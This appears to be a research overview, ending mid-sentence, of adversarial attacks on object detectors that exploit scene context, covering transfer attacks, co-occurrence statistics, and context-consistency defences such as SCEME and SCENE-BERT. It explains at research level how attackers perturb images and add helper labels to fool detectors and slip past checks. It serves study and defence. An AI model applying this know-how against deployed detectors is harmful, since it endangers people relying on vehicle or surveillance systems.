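# Black-box adversarial attacks on object detectors using scene context

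## Object detectors, small perturbations and black-box attacks

An object detector is a computer vision model that lists the objects in an image, with the position and category of each. Self-driving cars and surveillance cameras depend on such models. An adversarial attack changes the image's pixel values, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the detector's list is wrong. The attack is "black-box" when the attacker cannot see the detector's parameters.

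Some black-box attackers plan their changes to an image around the whole scene. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants a detector to label a bird as a table. The attacker also tries to make a chair appear nearby, because tables and chairs often occur together in photographs. The chair is meant to make the detector more likely to produce the false label. How much this helps depends on what detectors compute and how attackers perturb images.

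### What a detector returns

In the notation of *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), a detector outputs six numbers for each object: a category, four coordinates for a rectangular bounding box, and a confidence score. The number of objects varies from image to image, so the output has no fixed length. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image.

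*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, in which the network produces many more candidate boxes than appear in the final list. Each candidate has a centre, a width, a height, a probability for every class, and an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object. The software discards candidates with low confidence. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident of several heavily overlapping boxes and deletes the others. An attacker can target a candidate's position, size or scores, but a false label on a weak candidate never reaches the final list.

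To decide whether two boxes mark the same object, researchers use intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two squares are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways from the other by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33.

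The standard measure of a detector's overall quality is mean average precision (mAP). For one class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the ranking. Precision is the share of detections so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision at evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A match requires an IoU above a threshold that varies between studies. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the main COCO benchmark score, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Other studies use a single threshold, which gives higher numbers for the same detector. The fall in mAP within one study is therefore more informative than a comparison of mAP values between studies.

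The attacks covered here involve four families of detector:

- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN (2015) and Libra R-CNN (2019), first propose regions that may hold an object, then refine and label each one.
- One-stage detectors, such as YOLOv3 (2018) and RetinaNet (2017), predict boxes and labels in a single pass, starting from "anchors", preset boxes of various shapes spread over the image.
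- Anchor-free detectors, such as FoveaBox (2020), predict boxes without those presets.
- Transformer detectors, such as DETR (2020) and Deformable DETR (2021), use attention layers to relate different parts of the image, output a set of objects directly, and need no non-maximum suppression.

The boundaries between these types of detector are loose. Cai, Xie and colleagues list FreeAnchor (2019) as anchor-free, although it learns to match objects to anchors. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues class DETR as a one-stage anchor-free detector in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024). Two-stage and one-stage convolutional detectors led the field for most of a decade. As of August 2026, descendants of DETR hold the best results on the major benchmarks, according to Jayasundara and colleagues.

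### The perturbation and its budget

Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, an array of small positive and negative numbers that the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 10, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image by up to 10, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. The context-based attacks mostly use ε values of 10, 20 and 30. Many other studies use about 8, which appears as 0.031 because their pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

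Changes of this size do little harm when they are random. When Jayasundara and colleagues added random noise with a budget of 8 to COCO images, DETR's mAP fell from 42.1 to 39.9. A perturbation they computed for DETR within the same budget lowered it to 0.97.

The usual way to compute such a perturbation is an iterative signed-gradient method. In the form that Cai, Tan and Asif give for a targeted attack, each step is

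$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{t}),\,y^{*})\right)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the detector's own training loss, which measures how far the actual output is from $y^*$. At each step the attacker runs the detector on the current image and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount λ in the direction that lowers the loss. Finally the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts back any change that has gone beyond the budget. (In the equation that Cai, Xie and colleagues print, the letter ε stands for the step size instead.)

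Engineers train a detector by adjusting the network's weights until its output matches the correct labels for a fixed set of images. Here the attacker instead leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image until the output matches the false labels.

### TOG and the goals of an attack

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a family of detector attacks on this reversal in *TOG*, which stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". They took ten steps of about 2 with a budget of about 8. Without the projection to enforce that budget, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by about 20.

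The attacker sets the goal by choosing $y^*$ and the direction of the step. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct output and succeeds if it causes any error. A vanishing attack sets $y^*$ to an empty list and decreases the loss, so that the detector finds nothing. A fabrication attack instead increases the loss for the empty list, so that the detector reports many objects that are not there. Targeted mislabelling keeps the original boxes in $y^*$ but replaces their labels with ones the attacker chooses, such as "umbrella" for a stop sign.

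All of these attacks work when the attacker has full access to the detector. On the PASCAL VOC images, the vanishing attack cut the mAP of one YOLOv3 model from 83.43 to 0.31. The attack that made the model label each object with the class it had rated least likely for that object cut the mAP to 1.73.

Some earlier attacks, such as DAG and RAP, interfere with the region-proposal component of two-stage detectors, which one-stage detectors lack. TOG needs only a training loss through which the attacker can backpropagate. Chow and colleagues ran the untargeted version of TOG against Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detectors YOLOv3 and SSD. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 67.37 to 2.64, and each of the four YOLOv3 and SSD models fell below 1.

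Cai, Xie and colleagues built on TOG because of that generality. They kept its pixel-level machinery and changed what goes into $y^*$. Where a plain attack specifies one false label for the victim object (the object whose label the attacker wants to change), theirs specifies a list of labels and boxes, chosen partly by how often object classes appear together.

The goal also determines how to score an attack. An untargeted attack can ruin mAP without producing a particular false label, while an attack that relabels one object in a crowded image may barely change mAP. Nguyen and colleagues ran several published attacks against Faster R-CNN with ε = 10 and at most ten iterations. Untargeted TOG reduced mAP by 55.6% and the context-aware attack by 16.7%. This is weak evidence about which attack is better, since the context-aware one was not aimed at lowering mAP. For targeted mislabelling, researchers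 instead report a success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the detector gives the victim object the false label the attacker chose (the target label).

### Access, and why a perturbation may transfer

Computing the gradients for the update rule requires the detector's weights. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting, as in the TOG results above. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the weights of the victim detector, the one under attack. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the output, but searching for a perturbation this way often takes hundreds or thousands of submissions. Others get no feedback from the detector.

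The alternative is a transfer attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate detector, to which they have full access, and then uses the perturbed image against the victim detector. This relies on relevant similarities between the two models. Models trained for the same task on similar photographs tend to learn overlapping features, so a change that disrupts one may disrupt the other.

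How well perturbations transfer between models varies a great deal, even for classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed untargeted perturbations on one surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, with ε = 16. The basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fooled seven other classifiers without special defences between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time, with the lowest rate on a vision transformer. A cruder attack that takes one large step fooled ResNet-50 much less often (49.2%) but fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, more often (54.6% against 36.5%). The repeated small steps seem to fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Later methods reduce this problem. For example, GRA reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the vision transformer.

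An attack on a classifier has one label to change, but Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* that an attack on a detector has to deal with both the category and the location of one or more objects. The detector must assign the false label to a box in the right place, with enough confidence to pass its filtering, and it may generate boxes quite differently from the surrogate. The detection of one object can also depend on the others around it.

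Most classifiers are trained with the same loss, cross-entropy, so attacks on two classifiers minimise much the same quantity, but detectors have no common loss. Faster R-CNN has terms for its region proposals that YOLO lacks, and the sizes of the losses differ widely. These differences make it harder to attack several surrogates at once.

In Chow and colleagues' comparison, attacks transferred unevenly between detectors. Untargeted TOG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN severely degraded that model but lowered an SSD detector only from 76.11 to 75.80 mAP. Perturbations computed on a higher-resolution SSD model cut Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 35.98 mAP. All three models use the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, so a shared backbone does not guarantee that an attack will transfer well.

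Other evidence gives the backbone explanation more support. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. But Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, so the two share more than a backbone. The safest reading seems to be that of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested 49 pairings of surrogate and victim and found that a shared backbone generally helps attacks transfer, but not reliably.

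Attacks can also transfer to transformer detectors, though how well they do depends on the model. In results compiled by Jayasundara and colleagues, attacks computed on surrogates cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to between 12.7 and 28.6, mostly with a budget of about 16, and one much longer attack cut it further. The researchers describe these attacks as leaving DETR "largely intact", but the figures suggest otherwise. The attacks had a much smaller effect on DINO with a Swin-L backbone, a newer and stronger transformer detector, reducing its mAP from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7. The same model was much less resistant when the researchers attacked it with full access, which cut its mAP to 1.44.

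### The shared test bed

The context-based attacks and their closest rivals were evaluated on much the same test, which Cai, Xie and colleagues set out and Cai, Tan and Asif reused. The test uses 500 random images, each containing two to six objects, from each of two public collections: PASCAL VOC, with 20 object classes, and MS COCO, with 80 classes that include all of VOC's. In each image, the researchers randomly chose one detected object as the victim and a target label from the classes absent from the image. This prevented an object already in the scene from counting as a success by accident, but it also means that the target label often has no natural place in the scene.

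An attack succeeds if the detector outputs the target label in a box whose IoU with the victim object is above 0.3. This threshold is lenient enough that the two squares in the earlier example would pass, even though one is shifted by half its width. The original label does not have to disappear, so the attack also succeeds if the detector outputs both "bird" and "table" on the same spot.

Cai, Xie and colleagues used eight detectors, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR as victims. All eight came from one open-source library, MMDetection, and were trained on the same COCO images. For the VOC tests, the researchers ignored any detection outside VOC's 20 classes. A real attacker would probably know less about the victim's training data, and so would likely succeed less often than in these tests.

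The test bed is also dated. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of detector reliability, found only two detection methods trained on PASCAL VOC. Nguyen and colleagues tested perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with ε = 10, against more recent detectors. One version of Grounding DINO, which also learns from text, lost 4.1% of its mAP, compared with 2.5% under random noise of the same size.

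Even against the older victim detectors, a plain targeted attack usually fails. Cai, Xie and colleagues tested one based on TOG that changes only the victim object and ignores the rest of the scene. On VOC images with ε = 10, it succeeded only 40.0% of the time against Faster R-CNN and 53.8% against YOLOv3, the two surrogates, because a single perturbation had to fool both. Against the six victim detectors, the success rate ranged from 9.2% for Libra R-CNN to 27.4% for FreeAnchor. On COCO, which has four times as many classes, it ranged from 3.4% for DETR to 19.0% for Deformable DETR.

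## Scene context and how it is modelled

Scene context is everything in an image, apart from an object's own appearance, that helps to identify the object. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, give the example of a keyboard in a poor photograph. It is hard to recognise on its own but easy to guess when it lies in front of a monitor and beside a mouse. The term covers three things:

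- Co-occurrence is which classes appear in the same image, such as tables with chairs.
- Layout is where objects lie and how large they are relative to one another.
- Surrounding pixels are the grass, shadows, edges and parts of other objects around a box, which the detector's network takes in when it scores that box.

An attack plan is a list of labels and boxes, so it can specify co-occurrence and layout but not the surrounding pixels, which the perturbation also changes. The meaning of "spatial context" varies between papers. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the whole scene around an object. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) uses it for agreement between nearby regions of the same object, and calls relations between objects "object-object context".

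An object can fit its scene in one respect but not in another. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object of a randomly chosen class. Three vision-language models then classified whether the new object was plausible in its location, its size and its co-occurrence with the other objects. Their labels matched for 73,929 images, and in 88% of those the object was out of context in at least one of these respects.

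### Counting which classes appear together

Suppose an attacker has five photographs:

1. a table, two chairs and a person
2. a table and a chair
3. a person and a chair
4. a person and a bird
5. two people and a bird

To build a co-occurrence matrix, Cai, Rane and colleagues count the pairs of objects that share an image. Photograph 1 has two table–chair pairs (one for each chair), two chair–person pairs, one table–person pair and one chair–chair pair. Adding the pairs from the other photographs gives these raw counts:

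| | table | chair | person | bird | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| chair | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| person | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| bird | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

This matrix is symmetric, since a table–chair pair is also a chair–table pair. The next step is to divide each count $G(i,j)$ by the total of its row:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{G(i,j)}{\sum_k G(i,k)}$$

| class i | table | chair | person | bird |
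|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| chair | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0 |
| person | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| bird | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The result is no longer symmetric, because p(chair given table) is 3/4, or 0.75, while p(table given chair) is 3/7, or 0.43. The three chair-table pairs make up a smaller share of the chair's row because chairs also pair with people and with each other.

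Cai, Xie and colleagues describe each entry as the probability that class j appears in an image that contains class i, which is slightly misleading because their rows sum to 1. In the toy example, every photograph with a table also has a chair, so that probability is 1. The entry is 0.75 because it measures the share of the table's pairings that involve a chair. Since each row is a distribution over labels, an attacker can draw from it directly to choose a label for a helper object (one that gets a false label to make the target label fit the scene).

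Cai, Xie and colleagues built one matrix from VOC's training and validation images and another from COCO's training images, then compared them over the 20 classes the two datasets share. Matching rows had an average correlation of 0.90. They conclude that the two matrices are interchangeable, which would help an attacker who lacks the victim's training data.

The figure probably overstates the agreement, though. The "person" column is high in almost every row of both matrices, because people appear in photographs with nearly everything. A single very large entry heavily influences a correlation over 20 numbers, so two rows can correlate well simply because both peak at "person".

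A different statistic, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), corrects for common classes. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, define it as

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain class i and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both classes. It runs from −1 (the classes never meet) through 0 (they meet as often as chance predicts) to 1 (they always appear together). In the toy set, the chair's row gives "table" and "person" the same value, 0.43. The NPMI is 0.56 for chair and table but −0.20 for chair and person. People appear in four of the five photographs but in only two of the three with chairs, so a chair makes a person slightly less likely.

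The attacks of Cai, Xie and colleagues use the row-normalised counts. An attacker who samples from those rows will therefore often draw "person", which is little help in judging whether a scene suits a sofa or a boat.

### Distances and sizes

For layout, Cai, Xie and colleagues (December 2021) collect two more distributions for every pair of classes. The first covers the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Photographs differ in size, so they divide this distance by the length of the image's diagonal:

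$$d_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}}{L}, \qquad L=\sqrt{H^2+W^2}$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ are the two centres, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. An image 640 pixels wide and 480 high has a diagonal of 800 pixels. If a chair's centre lies 120 pixels to the right of a table's and 90 below it, the centres are 150 pixels apart. The normalised distance is then 150/800, or about 0.19, and it stays the same if the photograph's resolution is doubled.

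The size distribution is two-dimensional and covers the height and width of an object of class j, again divided by the diagonal, in images that also contain class i. A chair 160 pixels high and 80 wide in the same image contributes the point (0.20, 0.10). When a plan includes an invented helper object, the attacker takes its distance and size from the means of these distributions.

The distance and size measures are both crude. Distance has no direction, so a chair above a table scores the same as one beside it at the same distance. Size is relative to the image, not to the other object, so the distribution shows how large chairs tend to be in photographs with tables, but not how large a chair should be next to a particular table.

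### What pairwise statistics leave out

A table of label pairs cannot rule out odd combinations of three. Photographs may show dogs with beds, dogs with surfboards and occasionally surfboards with beds, while none shows all three. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples of distinct classes, and its training set has about 117,000 annotated images. Cai, Xie and colleagues considered modelling all the helper labels jointly but judged that it would take too much data. They instead draw each helper label separately given the target label, which assumes that the helpers are independent of one another once the target is known.

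Pair counts also obscure how many objects a scene should contain. One photograph of a table with 20 chairs adds as much to the table–chair entry as 20 photographs of a table with a single chair. None of the three sets of statistics specifies an object's position in the frame, although kites tend to be near the top of a photograph and tables near the bottom. A later attack avoids some of these limitations by comparing the plan with whole layouts from real photographs.

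### Distant pixels can change a detection

All of this helps an attacker only if the victim detector's output for one object depends on the rest of the scene. The design of modern detectors makes this possible. Saha and colleagues note that R-CNN, an early detector, ran its network separately on each proposed region, while Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO process the whole image in one pass. The pixels that can affect a given output form its receptive field, which in a deep network may span the entire image. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that influence within this field follows a roughly Gaussian curve, and that the area with a substantial effect is only a fraction of the full field.

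Saha and colleagues tested whether an attacker can exploit pixels far from an object. They placed a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the corner of 416-by-416-pixel VOC images, using only images where the patch touched no object of the class under attack. With full access to the detector, YOLOv2, they optimised the patch to suppress detections of that class. Mean average precision fell from 76.04 to 55.42. It was 76.33 with a white patch, 76.20 with random noise and 75.93 with a patch showing an out-of-place object.

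The researchers also built a version of YOLOv2 with much smaller filters in its later layers, so that each output depended on a smaller area. A corner patch optimised to work across many images had no effect on this version's accuracy (59.55 before, 59.57 after), while a similar patch cut the normal model's accuracy from 76.85 to 56.24. This is good evidence that the attack works through distant pixels. Shrinking the filters defends against the attack but lowers accuracy on clean images by 17 points. An alternative defence, which penalises the detector during training for relying on anything outside an object's box, kept clean accuracy at 76.09 and raised accuracy under attack to 64.84.

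But the experiment provides little evidence about semantic context. The successful patch was optimised noise with no meaning to a person, and the real object in the corner had almost no effect.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) found that adding an ordinary object to a photograph can change how a detector handles the other objects in it. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and slid it across the image, checking at each position whether the detections of the original objects had changed. By a fairly loose standard of change, 20.6% of positions affected them. The figure fell to 4.5% when the pasted object covered none of the originals, so most of the disruption came from blocking the view. The rest need not reflect learned associations between objects. The researchers suggest that hard edges around the pasted object and chain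 reactions in non-maximum suppression could contribute.

### How much companions and backgrounds matter

Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, asked how much a detector could gain from perfect knowledge of the other objects in the scene. They took Faster R-CNN's detections on COCO and split them by a fact drawn from the ground-truth annotations, such as "the image has another suitcase". They then re-ranked the detections to raise average precision as much as possible, and repeated this for many such facts. The largest possible gain was 5.5 points for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. For 70% of classes, the fact that gave the largest gain involved only co-occurrence, not position.

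These upper bounds are low, but they don't show whether Faster R-CNN relies on context. It may have little left to gain because appearance is enough, or because it already uses context. The more useful finding for the attacks is that context separated correct detections from wrong-class ones fairly well but hardly helped with badly placed boxes. A targeted attack produces a wrong-class detection, the kind of error that the other objects in the scene are best at exposing.

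In 2026, Gairola and colleagues tested newer detectors on COCO photographs, comparing those in which an object appears with typical companions (the top fifth by NPMI) with those in which its companions are atypical (the bottom fifth). With atypical companions, the average precision of Co-DINO, a transformer detector, was 9.5 points lower using a ResNet-50 backbone and 5.4 points lower using the larger Swin-L backbone. The gap was 6.3 points for Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector (one that looks for whatever classes a text prompt names).

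Photographs with unusual companion objects may be harder for other reasons, such as clutter, so the researchers also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes in which they controlled the number and type of objects. For a Co-DINO model with standard training, the gap was 2.9 points when only the background differed and 8.2 points with four companions. For Grounding DINO, the average gap shrank to 2.4 points. Companions seem to affect both detectors, but the open-vocabulary Grounding DINO depends on them much less than the results on COCO photographs suggest.

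In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) changed the background instead. They moved the objects from 1,079 single-object COCO images onto photographs of other places, then tested Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and three recent detectors (RF-DETR, D-FINE and YOLO26). Missed detections rose by 90% (Deformable DETR) to 227% (Faster R-CNN), while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. Unfamiliar settings therefore mostly made detectors miss the object and seldom made them report something else. When the researchers replaced the background with a plain colour and left all the objects in place, the detectors kept a mean of 95% of their average precision.

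The detectors did best when object and background appeared together about as often as chance predicts, rather than when the pairing was most typical. The share of objects that received any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5% on the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, 3.6% on the middle fifth and 9.9% on the most compatible fifth. The researchers suggest that a pasted object may violate detailed expectations about lighting or scale in a familiar setting. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because unmodified photographs showed a weaker version of it. Perhaps typical scenes are also more crowded. For an attacker, the most frequent pairing may therefore not give a false label the most support.

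Nearby objects can reduce a detector's confidence in each other. When *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) erased seals from images of ice, the detector sometimes became more confident about a neighbouring seal.

Open-vocabulary detectors have another source of context, the list of class names in the prompt. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened Grounding DINO-L's list from COCO's 80 names to eight and scored it on those eight classes. Its average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by 16.2 points. Adding the names of other objects in the image recovered 12.4 points, even though the detector could still report only the original eight classes. Adding the same number of classes absent from the image helped little. In one photograph, the detector reported a vase as a bowl until the prompt included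 more names.

This experiment comes closer than the others to what an attacker wants, because a change in context produced a false label in the right place. But the change was in the text prompt, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's prompt is missing part of the context, at least for detectors that mix text into their visual features. Detectors that keep text and visual features separate, such as OWLv2, changed little.

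### Influence and explicit checks

In the detectors above, any influence of context is implicit. It comes from the learned weights, varies in degree and never leads the detector to reject a scene as implausible. An explicit check, by contrast, is a separate rule that runs on the finished list of objects. Cai, Rane and colleagues use one that accepts a list only if every pair of its labels appears together in at least one training image. In the toy matrix, no photograph has both a chair and a bird, so "person, chair, bird" would fail however confident the detector was about each object.

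A detector's own use of context and a context check on its output can each exist without the other. An R-CNN-style detector that scores each region in isolation could still feed its output to such a check, while YOLOv2 has no check but responds to a patch in the corner of the image. Helper objects might therefore serve an attacker in two ways. They could make the victim detector more likely to report the target label, which depends on the kind of influence measured above. They could also get the finished list of detections past a check, which requires only that the detector report the helpers' false labels too.

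## Context-consistency checks as a defence

An attack that changes a single label often leaves a combination of objects that rarely or never appears in photographs. A defender can run a second system that flags any image whose labels form an unlikely combination. The attacker then has to fool the detector and also produce a believable combination.

Cai, Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a street scene in which a detector finds a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. Each pair of these labels is familiar from other photographs. Suppose an attacker changes the crosswalk to a boat. People appear with boats and with stop signs, but in this example boats and stop signs never appear together, so the check flags the image. If the attacker also changes the stop sign to water, the list becomes "person, boat, water". Every pair is familiar again and the check accepts the image, although two of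 the three labels are false. (The example is only an illustration, since COCO's 80 classes include neither crosswalks nor water.)

### The pairwise check

The check that Cai, Rane and colleagues define uses the raw co-occurrence counts $G(i,j)$, before anyone divides them by the row totals. The defender chooses a threshold η, and a list of detected objects passes if

$$G(i,j) > \eta \quad \text{for every two different labels } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the list.}$$

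Setting η = 0 gives the rule from the previous section, which approves a pair of labels if they appear together in at least one photograph. In one VOC image, an attack with randomly chosen labels made the victim detector report three chairs as a dog, a bus and a bird, but the check rejected this list of labels.

The rule is easy to fool in some cases and too strict in others. It checks only pairs, so it would accept the earlier example of a dog, a bed and a surfboard, where each pair appears in the training data but all three never appear together. The researchers treat any list that passes the check as a combination found in the training data, but this example shows that it may not be.

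The check can also make the opposite error on scenes that are genuine but rare. A boat on a trailer may stop at a junction, and if no training photograph shows a boat with a stop sign, the check will flag an unaltered image. Scenes with many classes are more likely to be flagged this way, because one unfamiliar pair is enough to reject the list, and the number of pairs grows from three with three classes to 28 with eight. A defender would have to measure false alarms on new photographs, because the training photographs all pass by construction at η = 0.

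A scene in which every object has the same label always passes, whatever the value of η, because the list contains no two different labels to compare. In one of the researchers' tests, the attacker wanted a detector to label a dog as a boat in a photograph that also showed a sofa, a cat and a person. The detector labelled the dog and the sofa as boats and missed the cat and the person. The researchers count this as a context-consistent success, although the sofa is still visible in the image. Requiring boats to have appeared with other boats would hardly help, since many photographs show more than one.

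### False alarms as η rises

Raising η removes pairs that were allowed only because they appeared in one or two unusual photographs, so the attacker has fewer combinations to choose from. It also rejects more genuine scenes. In the five-photograph example from the previous section, the counts are 3 for table and chair, 3 for chair and person, 3 for person and bird, and 1 for table and person. All five photographs pass at η = 0. At η = 1 the first one fails because it shows a table with a person. At η = 3 all five fail, but a false list of four birds would still pass.

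Because η applies to raw counts, it affects rare classes first. COCO has more than 100,000 labelled people and fewer than 1,000 hair dryers, according to *Connecting the Dots*. A threshold high enough to remove odd pairings with people might also reject a hair dryer beside a sink. A threshold on a measure that corrects for common classes, such as NPMI, would probably reduce this problem. Cai, Rane and colleagues report how often attacks get past the check but not how often clean photographs fail it, so their results don't show how high a defender could set η without causing too many false alarms.

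### SCEME: learning context from image features

A consistency check can use much more information than a table of object pairs that occur together. SCEME, the defence in *Connecting the Dots*, is built on Faster R-CNN and uses the features of every region the detector proposes. It treats each region as a node in a graph, adds a node for the whole scene, and passes information between the nodes. Learned gates control how much each region's features change in response to the other nodes, so the gate values reflect how the region relates to its surroundings. A region's features and gate values together form its "context profile".

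For each class, the researchers trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the profiles of clean objects. At test time, SCEME sends each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the label that the detector reported. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the speed-limit auto-encoder receives a profile unlike those it was trained on and should reconstruct it badly. SCEME raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is large enough.

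The researchers attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its parameters, perturbing one object or one patch of background at a time. They tried to make the detector mislabel an object, miss one or detect one that wasn't there, using either faint pixel changes or simulated stickers. On COCO they covered only 11 object classes, because many of the others had too few examples.

The measure used for the defence, SCEME, was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For attacks that cause mislabelling through faint pixel changes, SCEME's AUC was 0.938 on VOC and 0.959 on COCO. Feature squeezing, a defence that ignores context and compares the output for an image with the output for a smoothed, reduced-colour copy, scored 0.724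 and 0.681.

Relations between objects seem to explain only a small part of these good results. A baseline that used only co-occurrence statistics scored 0.675 and 0.605, while a version of SCEME with only the region's own features, and no gate values, reached 0.866 and 0.901. The full system also did about as well on images with one object (0.927 on VOC and 0.976 on COCO) as on images with six (0.912 and 0.965). Most of the signal probably comes from a mismatch between the region's features and its reported label. Those features include some information about the surroundings, but the results are still discouraging for any check that uses only a list of labels.

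The AUC also doesn't show how often SCEME would raise false alarms in use. In a separate test on 1,000 perturbed stop signs, SCEME caught 54% when the researchers allowed false alarms on 0.1% of clean regions, 74% at 1% and 93% at 10%. These false-alarm rates are per region, and an image has many regions. If a defender checked 100 clean regions per image and the errors were independent, a 0.1% rate would flag about 10% of clean images, and a 1% rate about 63%. Errors on overlapping regions are surely correlated, so the real figures would be lower, but they could still be too high for a camera that takes many images a second.

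### SCENE-BERT: treating the scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internals of Faster R-CNN, and a defender who changes the detector has to retrain it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, built a check called SCENE-BERT that needs only the detector's output. (Several of them had also worked on SCEME.)

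SCENE-BERT divides the image into a three-by-three grid and turns each detected object into a "word" that combines its class with the grid cell of its centre. VOC's 20 classes give 180 possible words and COCO's 80 give 720. The words for all the objects in an image form a sentence. Its language model learned to fill in hidden words in sentences made from human annotations. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each detected object in turn and records the model's confidence in the reported word, given all the others. The lowest confidence is the image's score, and a low score raises an alarm.

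Unlike the pairwise check, this model can learn that three objects don't belong together even when each pair does. It also uses position, and ignoring the grid cells lowered its AUC for all three kinds of attack on VOC. The table shows AUC for whole images when Yin and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with full access and ε = 10.

| Check | Images | Object mislabelled | Object hidden | Object invented |
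|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| SCENE-BERT | VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Feature squeezing | VOC | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SCENE-BERT | COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Feature squeezing | COCO | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

SCENE-BERT did about as well with YOLO in place of Faster R-CNN, without retraining. It is nearly useless against attacks that hide objects in COCO images. These images contain 7.7 objects on average, and removing one from the list of detected objects rarely makes the rest look odd.

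The two learned checks miss different attacks. SCENE-BERT caught a bird relabelled as a boat and a horse relabelled as a dining table, both of which SCEME missed. But it can't catch a false label that suits the scene, such as a bus relabelled as a car. The researchers argue that such attacks do less harm, because a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid hitting it. That is reasonable for collision avoidance but not for, say, a surveillance system looking for a bus.

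### ADC: attacking the check as well as the detector

All of these tests used attackers who ignored the defence. In *ADC* (2022), Yin, Li and colleagues instead attacked SCEME with perturbations designed to fool both the detector and the check. Their white-box attacker knows everything about both systems. Their grey-box attacker knows the design of the check, including what a context profile contains and how the auto-encoders use it, but not the parameters or training data. This attacker trains a copy of the whole system on similar images, computes the perturbation on the copy, and uses it against the original.

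The attack has three stages:

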